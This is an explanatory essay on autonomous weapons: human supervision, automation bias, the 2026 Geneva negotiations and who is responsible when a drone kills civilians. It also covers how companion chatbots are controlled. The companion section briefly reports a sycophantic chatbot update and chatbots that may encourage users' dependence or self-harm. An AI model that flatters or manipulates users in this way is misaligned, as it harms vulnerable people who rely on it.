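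Supervision can also fail because too little happens. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that people lose concentration when they watch a machine that hardly ever acts, such as a surveillance vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots. One remedy is to cut uneventful periods from the vessel's log and alert the operator only when the vessel detects a change or something ambiguous. The operator then depends on the machine to identify what is worth reporting.

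### Deferring to the machine

A supervisor with plenty of time may still fail to correct the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this by having students fly a simple flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention. The computer was usually right, but the researchers made it miss some events and recommend the wrong action for others.

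Students without the computer noticed 97% of the events it missed, while students who had it noticed only 59%. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed its advice about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong. Trained soldiers may do better than these students, who had nothing at stake, but the trained crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado also relied on a mistaken symbol.

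Automation bias makes a human check less effective than it appears. Suppose a drone is wrong about one target in 100, and an officer who looked at the pictures by herself would miss one mistake in 20. An army might multiply the two rates and expect one wrongful attack for every 2,000 targets. If the officer instead accepts 65% of the drone's mistakes, as the students did with their computer, the rate is about one in 150. Asking her to identify each target before she sees the drone's answer should help, but she may not have time.

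### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

An override gives a person only nominal control if nobody has time to use it or a tired officer never does. The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude such cases. Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it.

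The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this control in 2018. Under the *tracking* condition, the weapon must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles can meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, because the captain wants those missiles shot down and knows how the gun works. The drone that hits lead vehicles fails the tracking condition because it responds to a lorry's place in the column. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody has discovered what it learned.

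Umbrello (2021) argues in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* that control depends on a weapon's design as much as on what its operator does. In his view, "full" autonomy stops being a problem once military planning and engineering both keep the weapon tied to human decisions. This is plausible for the ship's gun but harder to accept for a drone over a town, where even good planning and design may leave nobody able to respond to what the drone finds.

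The American directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

The tests of human judgement and meaningful control can give different results. An officer who spends a week studying a drone's test results, the map and her lawyers' advice before launching it into a valley where no radio signal can reach it has used a good deal of judgement. Whether she has meaningful control depends on how tightly she limited the drone and whether she understands what it learned in training. An operator who has to approve an attack every four seconds has a direct means of control but hardly any chance to use judgement.

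The American wording therefore correctly draws attention to the quality of the decision, which a demand for control can miss. But it sets no minimum, and the Pentagon decides what counts as "appropriate". "Meaningful" is vague too, and Devitt calls it subjective and ambiguous. The American wording may also change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive.

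### Orders written in advance

If a commander can't supervise a weapon during its mission, she can try to make the important decisions before it leaves. Devitt proposes that she record them in an *advance control directive*. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive listing the treatments she would refuse if she became too ill to decide.

A commander would first work through situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people who have operational experience. They would slow the simulation down for a weapon that acts in milliseconds and speed it up for one that takes weeks, to examine its decisions at a human pace. The directive would then describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also state which functions the manufacturer is responsible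 for and which behaviour the commander authorises. When she signs it, she accepts responsibility for what the weapon does within those terms while it is out of contact.

One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a torpedo sent to disable a ship. Imagine that a navy wants to keep an enemy frigate in port. It sends an underwater vehicle to wait outside the harbour for six hours, during which nobody can contact it, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. The commander's directive might include these terms:

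- It may attack only a ship whose engine noise and hull match the frigate's.
- It may fire only inside a marked area, and not within 500 metres of any other vessel.
- It must aim at the propellers, since the purpose is to stop the ship and not to sink it.
- If its sensors disagree, or the six hours run out, it must disarm and return.

In simulation, the team discovers that a ferry leaves at 7 a.m. and often passes close to the frigate's berth. The commander changes the directive so that the vehicle can't fire between 6.45 and 7.30, then signs it.

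At 5 a.m. the ferry hits a rock and sinks while returning from an unscheduled trip. The frigate goes out to rescue the passengers, who are in the water around it. No other vessel is within 500 metres. The vehicle fires because its sensors all identify the frigate's hull and engines as a match. It has followed every term of the directive, but its commander would have stopped it if that had been possible.

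Nobody can foresee every such situation. If ten things about a mission can each go one of two ways, there are 1,024 combinations, and with 20 there are more than a million. The commander could forbid the vehicle to fire in any situation the team hasn't considered, but the vehicle would have to recognise that the situation was new. If it can't detect swimmers, this rescue looks like an ordinary departure.

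Devitt cites considerable evidence that advance care directives often don't improve the outcomes that matter to patients. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations with doctors go deep enough to cover what happens. Military plans have the same weakness. In the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient or a battle, can be confined to a few functions and will keep to what the commander authorised. That helps prevent a machine from improvising, but the frigate was hit because the machine followed its instructions exactly.

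The proposal is most useful where few things can happen, such as on the open sea or when defending a computer network. In a town, the document would be long and would give a commander a false sense of having thought of everything. Investigators could still use it to see what she had considered and what she had accepted. Devitt adds that a commander who received incomplete information before signing hasn't made a free decision, just as a patient's consent is invalid if her doctor misled her.

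### What governments agreed in Geneva

Diplomats have been trying to write some of these controls into international rules. On 4 September 2026, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument, but these create no binding obligations. Italy's disarmament representation (2026) reports that all 128 parties to the convention agreed to the elements.

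The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and set out prohibitions and regulations. They require control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and specify how people exercise that control and judgement. They also cover responsibility, accountability, and measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life.

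The Geneva description depends on what a weapon can do, not what its makers intended it for. Another United Nations transcript shows that In den Bosch said this before the adoption. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but procedure requires it to wait for an operator's decision. It might therefore count as autonomous under the Geneva description and semi-autonomous under the American one. For groups of targets, both descriptions distinguish between a particular formation that a person has identified and a general class of target.

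Some of the text became weaker in the final days. In den Bosch removed one paragraph because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, he explained on 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. He also changed a requirement to ensure understanding of a weapon's effects into one that those effects *can* be understood, so a commander who doesn't understand them might still satisfy it.

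The requirement for human involvement changed too. A March Reuters report carried by ThePrint quotes the draft as proposing "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September, delegates were calling it "control and human judgment", and a discussion held alongside the talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control. It also understood the text to allow a weapon to perform autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised earlier. On that reading, Devitt's advance control directive could satisfy the requirement.

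Despite the agreement, states disagreed widely about what should come next. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The United States praised the elements, especially those on control and human judgement, and asked for several more years of detailed work. It suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions and a voluntary exchange of information about what states already do. According to ThePrint, both countries opposed binding rules because they thought existing law was enough.

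Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate wouldn't settle anything, and it called for negotiations, as did South Africa and Switzerland. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and non-binding parts. France also favoured negotiations but offered to work on any mandate everyone could accept. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, wanted faster action and called for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year.

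The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty, but objected that it didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people or limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states during the November review conference to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". According to Qubit, an ICRC director explained after the conference that the organization's position is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

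The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The states that wanted a treaty had instead asked for a mandate to *negotiate* one. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel had held up the talks, mainly because they didn't want the result to bind them. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

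Both descriptions are fair. The group now has a text that every party has accepted and a mandate to turn its work into an instrument, and both are new. But the convention works by consensus, so any state will still be able to block a binding protocol in 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the General Assembly in October, according to Anews. Those states could negotiate a treaty through the Assembly, where no country has a veto. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned that leaving the convention for a separate process might deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main military powers would also not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

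### Who can switch off a companion?

In principle, people have far more control over a companion AI than over a drone. Enemies don't jam companions, and a user who tires of a chatbot can close the app. The provider can also change every copy remotely, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update.

But the person who supervises the companion is also the person it influences. A drone's operator may trust it too much, but the drone doesn't flatter her. If the widower wonders whether he is talking to the chatbot too much, he may well ask the chatbot. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots described earlier, some people came to want theirs more while enjoying it less, so wanting to continue is poor evidence that a user doesn't need to stop.

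Parents can supervise a child's chatbot use from outside the conversation. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can block use during set hours and turn off features such as voice and memory. The parent can't normally read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs that the teenager is in serious danger of self-harm. The teenager can avoid these controls by opening another account or using a different chatbot.

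Alerts depend on a threshold, as weapons do. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are in crisis in a given week. If the software detects 90% of those in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about one alert in 12 will be real. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alerts, but this means strangers read teenagers' most private messages. A higher threshold would protect more teenagers' privacy but miss more of those in danger. In a few cases, the parent who receives the alert is causing the distress.

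Providers also use crisis protocols, which tell a chatbot what to do when a user talks about suicide. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion providers to have one and to refer such users to crisis services. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. A protocol has the same difficulty as an advance control directive, because somebody must anticipate how a person in danger will talk, and a user may never mention suicide directly. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which are the kind people have with companions.

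A provider can also remove the companion altogether. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Removal is a much more reliable control than an alert, but it also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who used it harmlessly, including some who relied on it.

### When the provider changes the companion

Adults can suffer too when a provider changes a companion they are attached to. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Many users complained that their companions had become cold or no longer seemed like the same person, and moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide helplines. The following month, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before the change.

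OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In April, it had needed to correct the same model's flattery. Users' grief is good evidence that a change can hurt them, but weak evidence that the change was wrong, because people can become attached to behaviour that a provider ought to remove.

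A companion AI can stop working because its maker closes, even if nobody has decided that it needs correcting. The American company Embodied sold a talking robot called Moxie to families for about $800. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing after losing its funding. Moxie relied on the company's servers for conversation, so parents had to explain to young children why their friend would soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let technically able owners run the robot themselves.

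An army can ground a faulty drone at once because nobody relies on it for company. A companion provider has to weigh the harm of leaving a fault in place against the harm of a sudden change. If a chatbot is encouraging people to hurt themselves, the provider should stop it immediately and offer them help. If the provider is retiring an old model only to save money, it can give users several months' notice and let them keep their conversations.

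## Who answers when a weapon departs from its designers' intent?

In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting in farming country at harvest time. On a colonel's orders, a sergeant launches a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Its manufacturer trained it to attack artillery vehicles. It comes across a truck towing a grain auger, a long steel tube on wheels that lifts grain into a silo. The drone's software classifies the tube as a gun barrel, and the drone attacks, killing the farmer, his two sons and a neighbour.

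Nobody wanted this to happen. The munition had passed its legal review, and the colonel had confined it to an area from which enemy guns had fired that morning. The company had trained and tested the munition on thousands of pictures, but none of them showed an auger. The farmer's widow may want somebody punished, or compensation, or to know why her family died, and she may get one of these without the others.

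### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name, though it is about learning machines in general and hardly mentions weapons. Matthias argues that a person can justly be held responsible for something only if she had suitable control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible because nobody expects candles to explode.

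Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting themselves to the traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The maker also couldn't have prevented all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what these machines do. He thinks society can't manage without them, so he asks for changes to morality and law rather than for the machines to be abandoned.

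Three years later, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned a similar argument against weapons and concluded that armies should not use them. Put together, the two arguments run like this:

1. People are responsible only for what they can control.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a sufficiently autonomous weapon control what it does.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
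4. So nobody is responsible for some of the deaths it causes.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft but didn't determine what it did. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. If it could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its reason for sending machines. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape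 their commanders' control but too young to answer for what they do.

He also explains why somebody must be responsible. Accepting responsibility for killing an enemy is the least respect we owe him, and without it we treat him "like vermin". The enemy's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why.

Critics reject different steps of Sparrow's argument. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, challenges the claim about users, because somebody still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. It concedes that this can seem unfair when the weapon behaves unpredictably. Heller's view that autonomous weapons only carry out rules people gave them challenges the same step. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim about punishment. This objection would not help the widow, since the munition blew itself up and could not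 have suffered anyway. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

Matthias's requirement of control can also be challenged. He dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error. But people often answer for risks they chose to take. A man who fires a rifle into a wood where families walk is responsible if he hits someone, even though he had no control over who was there. If the colonel knew that the munition hit a civilian vehicle on one mission in 400, she chose to take that risk. This leaves a responsibility gap only where nobody knew about the risk and nobody should have discovered it, which may be true of the auger.

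Sparrow's moral premise also covers fewer weapons than it appears to. If a munition makes 100 attacks and 98 of them destroy enemy guns, the colonel is plainly responsible for those 98, so it is typically possible to hold someone responsible. Sparrow could reply that the other two matter most, because he insists on responsibility specifically for civilian deaths. But armies using ordinary artillery also kill some civilians through errors nobody could have foreseen.

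The farm truck isn't a clear example of Sparrow's gap. He accepts that using a weapon that merely hits the wrong target sometimes is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who ordered the fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. The munition didn't choose to kill a family. Its software, unlike that of Matthias's lifts, also stopped learning before the company delivered it. But as Matthias argues, engineers still can't look inside a trained neural network to see what it has failed to learn.

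### The sergeant and the colonel

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. To convict the sergeant, a prosecutor would have to prove he meant to attack civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The sergeant expected the munition to find guns, so he would almost certainly not be convicted.

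His legal position would be worse if the munition sent back video. Suppose he recognised a farm truck with people in it, had five seconds and a working abort button, and did nothing. A prosecutor could argue that he had chosen to let an attack on civilians continue. His lawyer would reply that he had directed the attack at artillery and had only failed to stop it. It would count against him that he had a duty to call off an attack if the target turned out to be civilian. If he missed the truck because he was looking at his phone, he was negligent, which is not enough for this war crime, but his own army could still punish him for neglecting his duty.

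The same test of intent applies to the colonel who ordered the launch. Her case is harder if she was reckless, meaning that she knew of a serious and unjustified risk and took it anyway. Suppose she had read a warning that the munition mistakes augers for guns, and launched it at harvest time without checking the roads. International courts have disagreed about whether that would make her a war criminal. In 2003, judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. The colonel might therefore be guilty under only one of these approaches, and national courts may apply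 a third standard.

Repeated use raises a further difficulty. If the munition kills civilians on one mission in 400, the probability that at least one of 2,000 missions will do so is

1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A general who orders all 2,000 missions can be practically certain that some civilians will die. But a prosecutor would normally have to prove intent for a particular attack, and the risk in any one mission was only 0.25 per cent. The general would probably escape conviction for the same reason as the sergeant, even though he knew much more about what would happen.

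A prosecutor might turn to command responsibility, because it requires less knowledge on the part of the accused. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so this seems a promising way to convict a careless commander.

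Command responsibility doesn't work here because the munition is not a subordinate. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, explains that the doctrine assumes a relationship between human beings. A commander must make sure her subordinates know the law, and must prevent or punish their crimes. She can't teach the law to a munition or send it for trial. Article 28 also requires somebody to have committed a crime. Neither the munition nor the sergeant had criminal intent, so there was no crime for the colonel to prevent. If the sergeant had been launching munitions at farm trucks for fun, and the colonel should have known about it, Article 28 would apply to the colonel in the ordinary way.

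For the same reason, Kgomosotho objects to calling a person who operates an AI system its "commander". The policy note also criticises the phrase "unintended engagement" in the American directive on autonomous weapons. The law excuses a soldier's mistake only if a reasonable commander, acting in good faith and taking all feasible precautions, could have made it. A machine can't be reasonable or act in good faith, so, on this view, its errors shouldn't get the same excuse. That is a useful warning against treating four deaths as a technical fault. But a court can still ask whether the colonel made a reasonable mistake when she trusted the munition, so she may still be excused.

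Militaries are often lenient even when people choose the target themselves. In August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for hours, believing its driver was planning a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. There appears to be no publicly known prosecution over an attack in which an autonomous weapon chose the target. The alleged Kargu-2 attack in Libya would be an obvious candidate for prosecution, but the facts are still in dispute.

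### The programmer

A programmer who helped to train the munition would be even harder to convict. A prosecutor would probably have to show that she assisted a war crime and did so for the purpose of making it easier to commit. If nobody committed a war crime, she can't have assisted one. She would probably face no charge unless she deliberately trained the munition to hit farm trucks.

Sparrow gives two reasons for thinking this fair. If the company told the army that the munition sometimes attacks the wrong things, the army took on that risk by using it. And the more a weapon learns from its surroundings, the less its actions reflect what the programmer wrote. The first reason depends on an honest warning, and the company can't have warned the army about augers if it never thought of them. Whether it should have thought of them depends on what it knew about where the munition would fly.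 A team that trains a munition for a grain-growing region and includes no farm machinery in the training data has probably been careless.

In some countries, a programmer whose gross negligence kills someone could in theory face a manslaughter charge. But dozens of people may have worked on the software, and a prosecutor would have to link one person's negligence to the missing pictures.

### The company that made it

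The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it can't prosecute the company. The widow could try to sue it for defective design or negligence. If the company is American and supplied the American military, she would face two obstacles that have defeated many earlier claims, though a 2026 ruling weakened one of them.

Both protections come from the immunity of the U.S. government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of wrongful harm, with exceptions. One covers officials' use of discretion, including their choice of military designs. Another bars claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Neither exception mentions contractors, but judges extended similar protection to them so that lawsuits wouldn't interfere with the government's decisions.

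The first obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash during training, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required an outward-opening hatch, so the company couldn't satisfy both the contract and the safety standard the father relied on. According to the Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), *Boyle* protects a supplier when the United States approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the United States about the dangers involved.

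Whether this would protect the munition's maker depends on the contract. If the army required the munition to attack any wheeled vehicle with a tube longer than three metres, and the company warned that this would include farm machinery, the company would probably be safe, because the army chose the design that killed the family. But the contract may only have required the munition to recognise 95% of artillery vehicles, leaving the company to choose the training pictures. That resembles an example in *Boyle* in which the government specifies only how much cooling an air conditioner must provide. The manufacturer can still include a safety feature that state law requires, so the order is no defence for leaving it out. The company would also have no defence under *Boyle* if the contract required a sound lens and a cracked one caused the error.

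The second, wider obstacle was a rule in several federal appeals courts that people couldn't sue contractors over harm arising from combat if the military had kept command of the activity, even when the contractor had disobeyed the military. *Hencely* rejected that rule in April 2026. The case concerned a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016 he built a bomb with tools from the base and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, was permanently disabled. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's failure to supervise him as instructed.

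The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let Hencely's claim proceed. It held that a contractor is immune when the government ordered or authorised the conduct at issue, not merely because the harm occurred in a war zone. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, feared that juries would judge military decisions and that lawyers would demand sensitive documents and question commanders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026), the ruling also overturned the tests that other appeals courts, including those in Washington and Philadelphia, had used.

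Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) explains that people can now pursue such claims by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted. If the army told the company to train the munition on local farm machinery, and the company skipped this to save money, the widow's claim has a much better chance than it would have had a year earlier. But if the company did everything the contract required, it followed the government's instructions, even if nobody intended the attack.

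The widow would still have a hard case. The court in *Hencely* decided only that federal law didn't block the claim, not that Fluor had to pay. She would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, and the evidence may be secret. The company would argue that the colonel's order to launch was the military's own decision, and a court might agree. Hencely was also an American soldier injured on an American base, and judges may be less willing to let foreign civilians sue over an attack during a battle.

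The closest precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, an American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and several companies for defects in Aegis, the ship's air defence system, but lost against both. Courts can no longer dismiss a claim like the one against the companies simply because the deaths occurred in combat, so a court might now examine it more closely. The case is an imperfect guide to autonomous weapons, however, because the ship's crew decided to fire.

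### The state

The state that sent the munition can be responsible even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that autonomous weapons create no special gap in state responsibility. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its obligations. In principle, the state of mind of the people involved doesn't matter, and nobody has to show that they controlled each result. Matthias's first premise therefore doesn't hold for the legal responsibility of states.

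Attribution is easy in the farm-truck case. The colonel is an officer of the state, so her decision to use the munition counts as the state's act, even if she exceeded her orders. Proving a breach is much harder, because humanitarian law may permit an honest and reasonable mistake.

Pacholska illustrates this with villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection. They approach a military base, where an automated defence system identifies them as a threat. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander approves the attack. If no further precautions were feasible, she argues, there may be no breach, so the state isn't responsible for the deaths. In the other, the system fires without waiting for confirmation, and the state is responsible because its commander used a weapon that attacked before anyone had done everything feasible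 to check the target.

Lawyers disagree about the first version. Some think attacking civilians breaches the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed. Kgomosotho also holds that the law judges attacks by their effects. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view, that intent matters. In 2005, for example, a commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also treat intent as part of the rule.

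The result for the farm truck therefore depends mostly on the colonel's precautions. If she could have used an available surveillance drone to check the roads for harvest traffic, the state probably breached its duties. If she had done everything feasible, it may owe the widow nothing. Pacholska rightly points out that this gap comes from the rules on mistakes, not from AI, and would be just as wide if a sentry had misidentified the truck. But an army that replaces 100 attacks a year with 5,000 cheap ones may kill many more people through reasonable mistakes, which could leave many more families without compensation.

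Even when a state has clearly broken the law, the widow usually can't make it compensate her. Under traditional international law, her own government would have to bring the claim, and few international courts can hear a case unless both states have accepted their authority. American courts won't let her sue the U.S. government over combat.

States sometimes pay anyway, without admitting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner. Such payments can help a family, but Pacholska notes that they don't show whether an attack was lawful, because states also make them for obvious violations.

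### Guilt, blame and explanation

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look more uniform than it is. Changing a few facts about the farm truck can produce a case where someone is morally to blame but no one can be convicted, or one where we can explain what happened but no one is to blame.

| What people knew or did | Guilt of a war crime | Moral blame | Explanation for the widow |
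|---|---|---|---|
| The colonel recognised the farmer and used the munition to take revenge on him. | The colonel | The colonel | She knows the reason but is likely to lie. |
| The colonel knew that the munition mistakes augers for guns and launched it without checking the roads. | Disputed, because courts disagree about recklessness | The colonel | The army has it, if it releases the warning she read. |
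| The company's managers found the fault and hid it. | Probably nobody | The managers | It is in the company's files. |
| Nobody knew of the fault or could reasonably have found it. | Nobody | Perhaps nobody | It depends on what data survived the explosion. |

Moral blame reaches further than criminal law in the second and third cases. This is often reasonable, because a criminal court can take away someone's freedom and should demand more proof than a newspaper or a neighbour does. A company that hides a fault may escape a war-crimes trial but still deserve contempt, and it may lose a civil case, where the widow would need less proof than a prosecutor.

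In the last case there may be nobody to blame. The sergeant may still feel terrible, as a careful driver would if a child ran in front of his car. We would think less of him if he shrugged and said the software did it. He can apologise and help find out what happened without being guilty of anything.

The duty to explain doesn't depend on guilt either. People expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make it harder to work out who was responsible. A proper explanation to the widow would cover why the army sent the munition there, what the tests had shown, and why the software mistook an auger for a gun. Perhaps no single person knows all of this, but the state can order the colonel, the engineers and the legal reviewers to provide their parts. If it refuses, she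 lacks an explanation because of the state's choice, not because the weapon was autonomous.

Sparrow's demand for respect seems partly satisfied if the state investigates honestly, admits what it did and pays compensation. He would probably say this isn't enough, because relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and nobody had a reason for killing these four people. But when a stray artillery shell kills people, nobody had a reason for killing them either.

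### Proposals to close the gap

Each of the main proposals helps with part of the problem. In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a category of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the person responsible must pay damages. Autonomous weapons may cause serious violations of humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so she wants states to answer for those violations even when no one is a war criminal. This would cover a case where the colonel carelessly failed to check the roads. But if a reasonable mistake isn't a violation, the careful colonel's state would still owe nothing. The widow would also need a court or commission to hear her claim, and states that already avoid such courts have little reason to create one.

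Strict liability would remove the first difficulty, because the state would have to pay for civilian deaths however careful its soldiers had been. International law already has a similar rule for satellites. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Under such a rule for weapons, the widow would only have to show that the weapon killed her family and that they were civilians.

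One objection is that payment may become an ordinary cost of using the weapon. A state whose munitions killed 80 civilians a year would pay $8 million at $100,000 per death, a small sum for a large army. A second objection is that a rule limited to autonomous weapons might encourage armies to use less accurate ones that the rule doesn't cover. An army that had to pay for every mistake by an accurate drone, but not for reasonable mistakes by its artillery, could save money by shelling the area instead. A rule that covered all weapons would avoid this, but states would be less likely to accept it because it would cost them more.

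Pacholska suggests a smaller change for future weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation and that nobody can stop once they attack. International law could treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, so that its conduct counted as the state's own. This would spare a commander who had used a properly reviewed weapon as intended. The farm-truck munition wouldn't qualify, since it looks for a type of target that people chose. A breach could still be hard to establish if distinction forbids only intentional attacks on civilians, because attributing the weapon's conduct to the state doesn't show that the state intended such an attack. Pacholska leaves open how the rules for human officials would apply to machines.

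Another proposal is to make a named commander responsible for each weapon, for example through Devitt's advance control directive, in which a commander signs the terms of a mission beforehand. Everyone would know whom to ask afterwards, and an officer whose name is on the document might read the test results more carefully. But Sparrow warns that this could punish officers for things they couldn't control. A commander can agree in advance to explain an attack, or to lose her command if it goes badly, but signing a form can't make her guilty of killing a family. An army might also give the form to a junior officer who is in no position to refuse it. The fairest version would punish the commander for failing to carry out specific duties, such as checking the roads, and not for every bad result.

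Congress could decide how far US contractors should be liable. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed some options, which included leaving the matter to the courts, restoring broad protection for contractors in combat, and limiting protection to companies that followed specific government orders. The third option would give the munition's maker a stronger reason to look for augers before an attack than a general promise of responsible AI would. Its opponents could repeat Alito's objection that trials would expose military secrets and let courts second-guess commanders. Companies might also charge more for weapons or refuse to make them.

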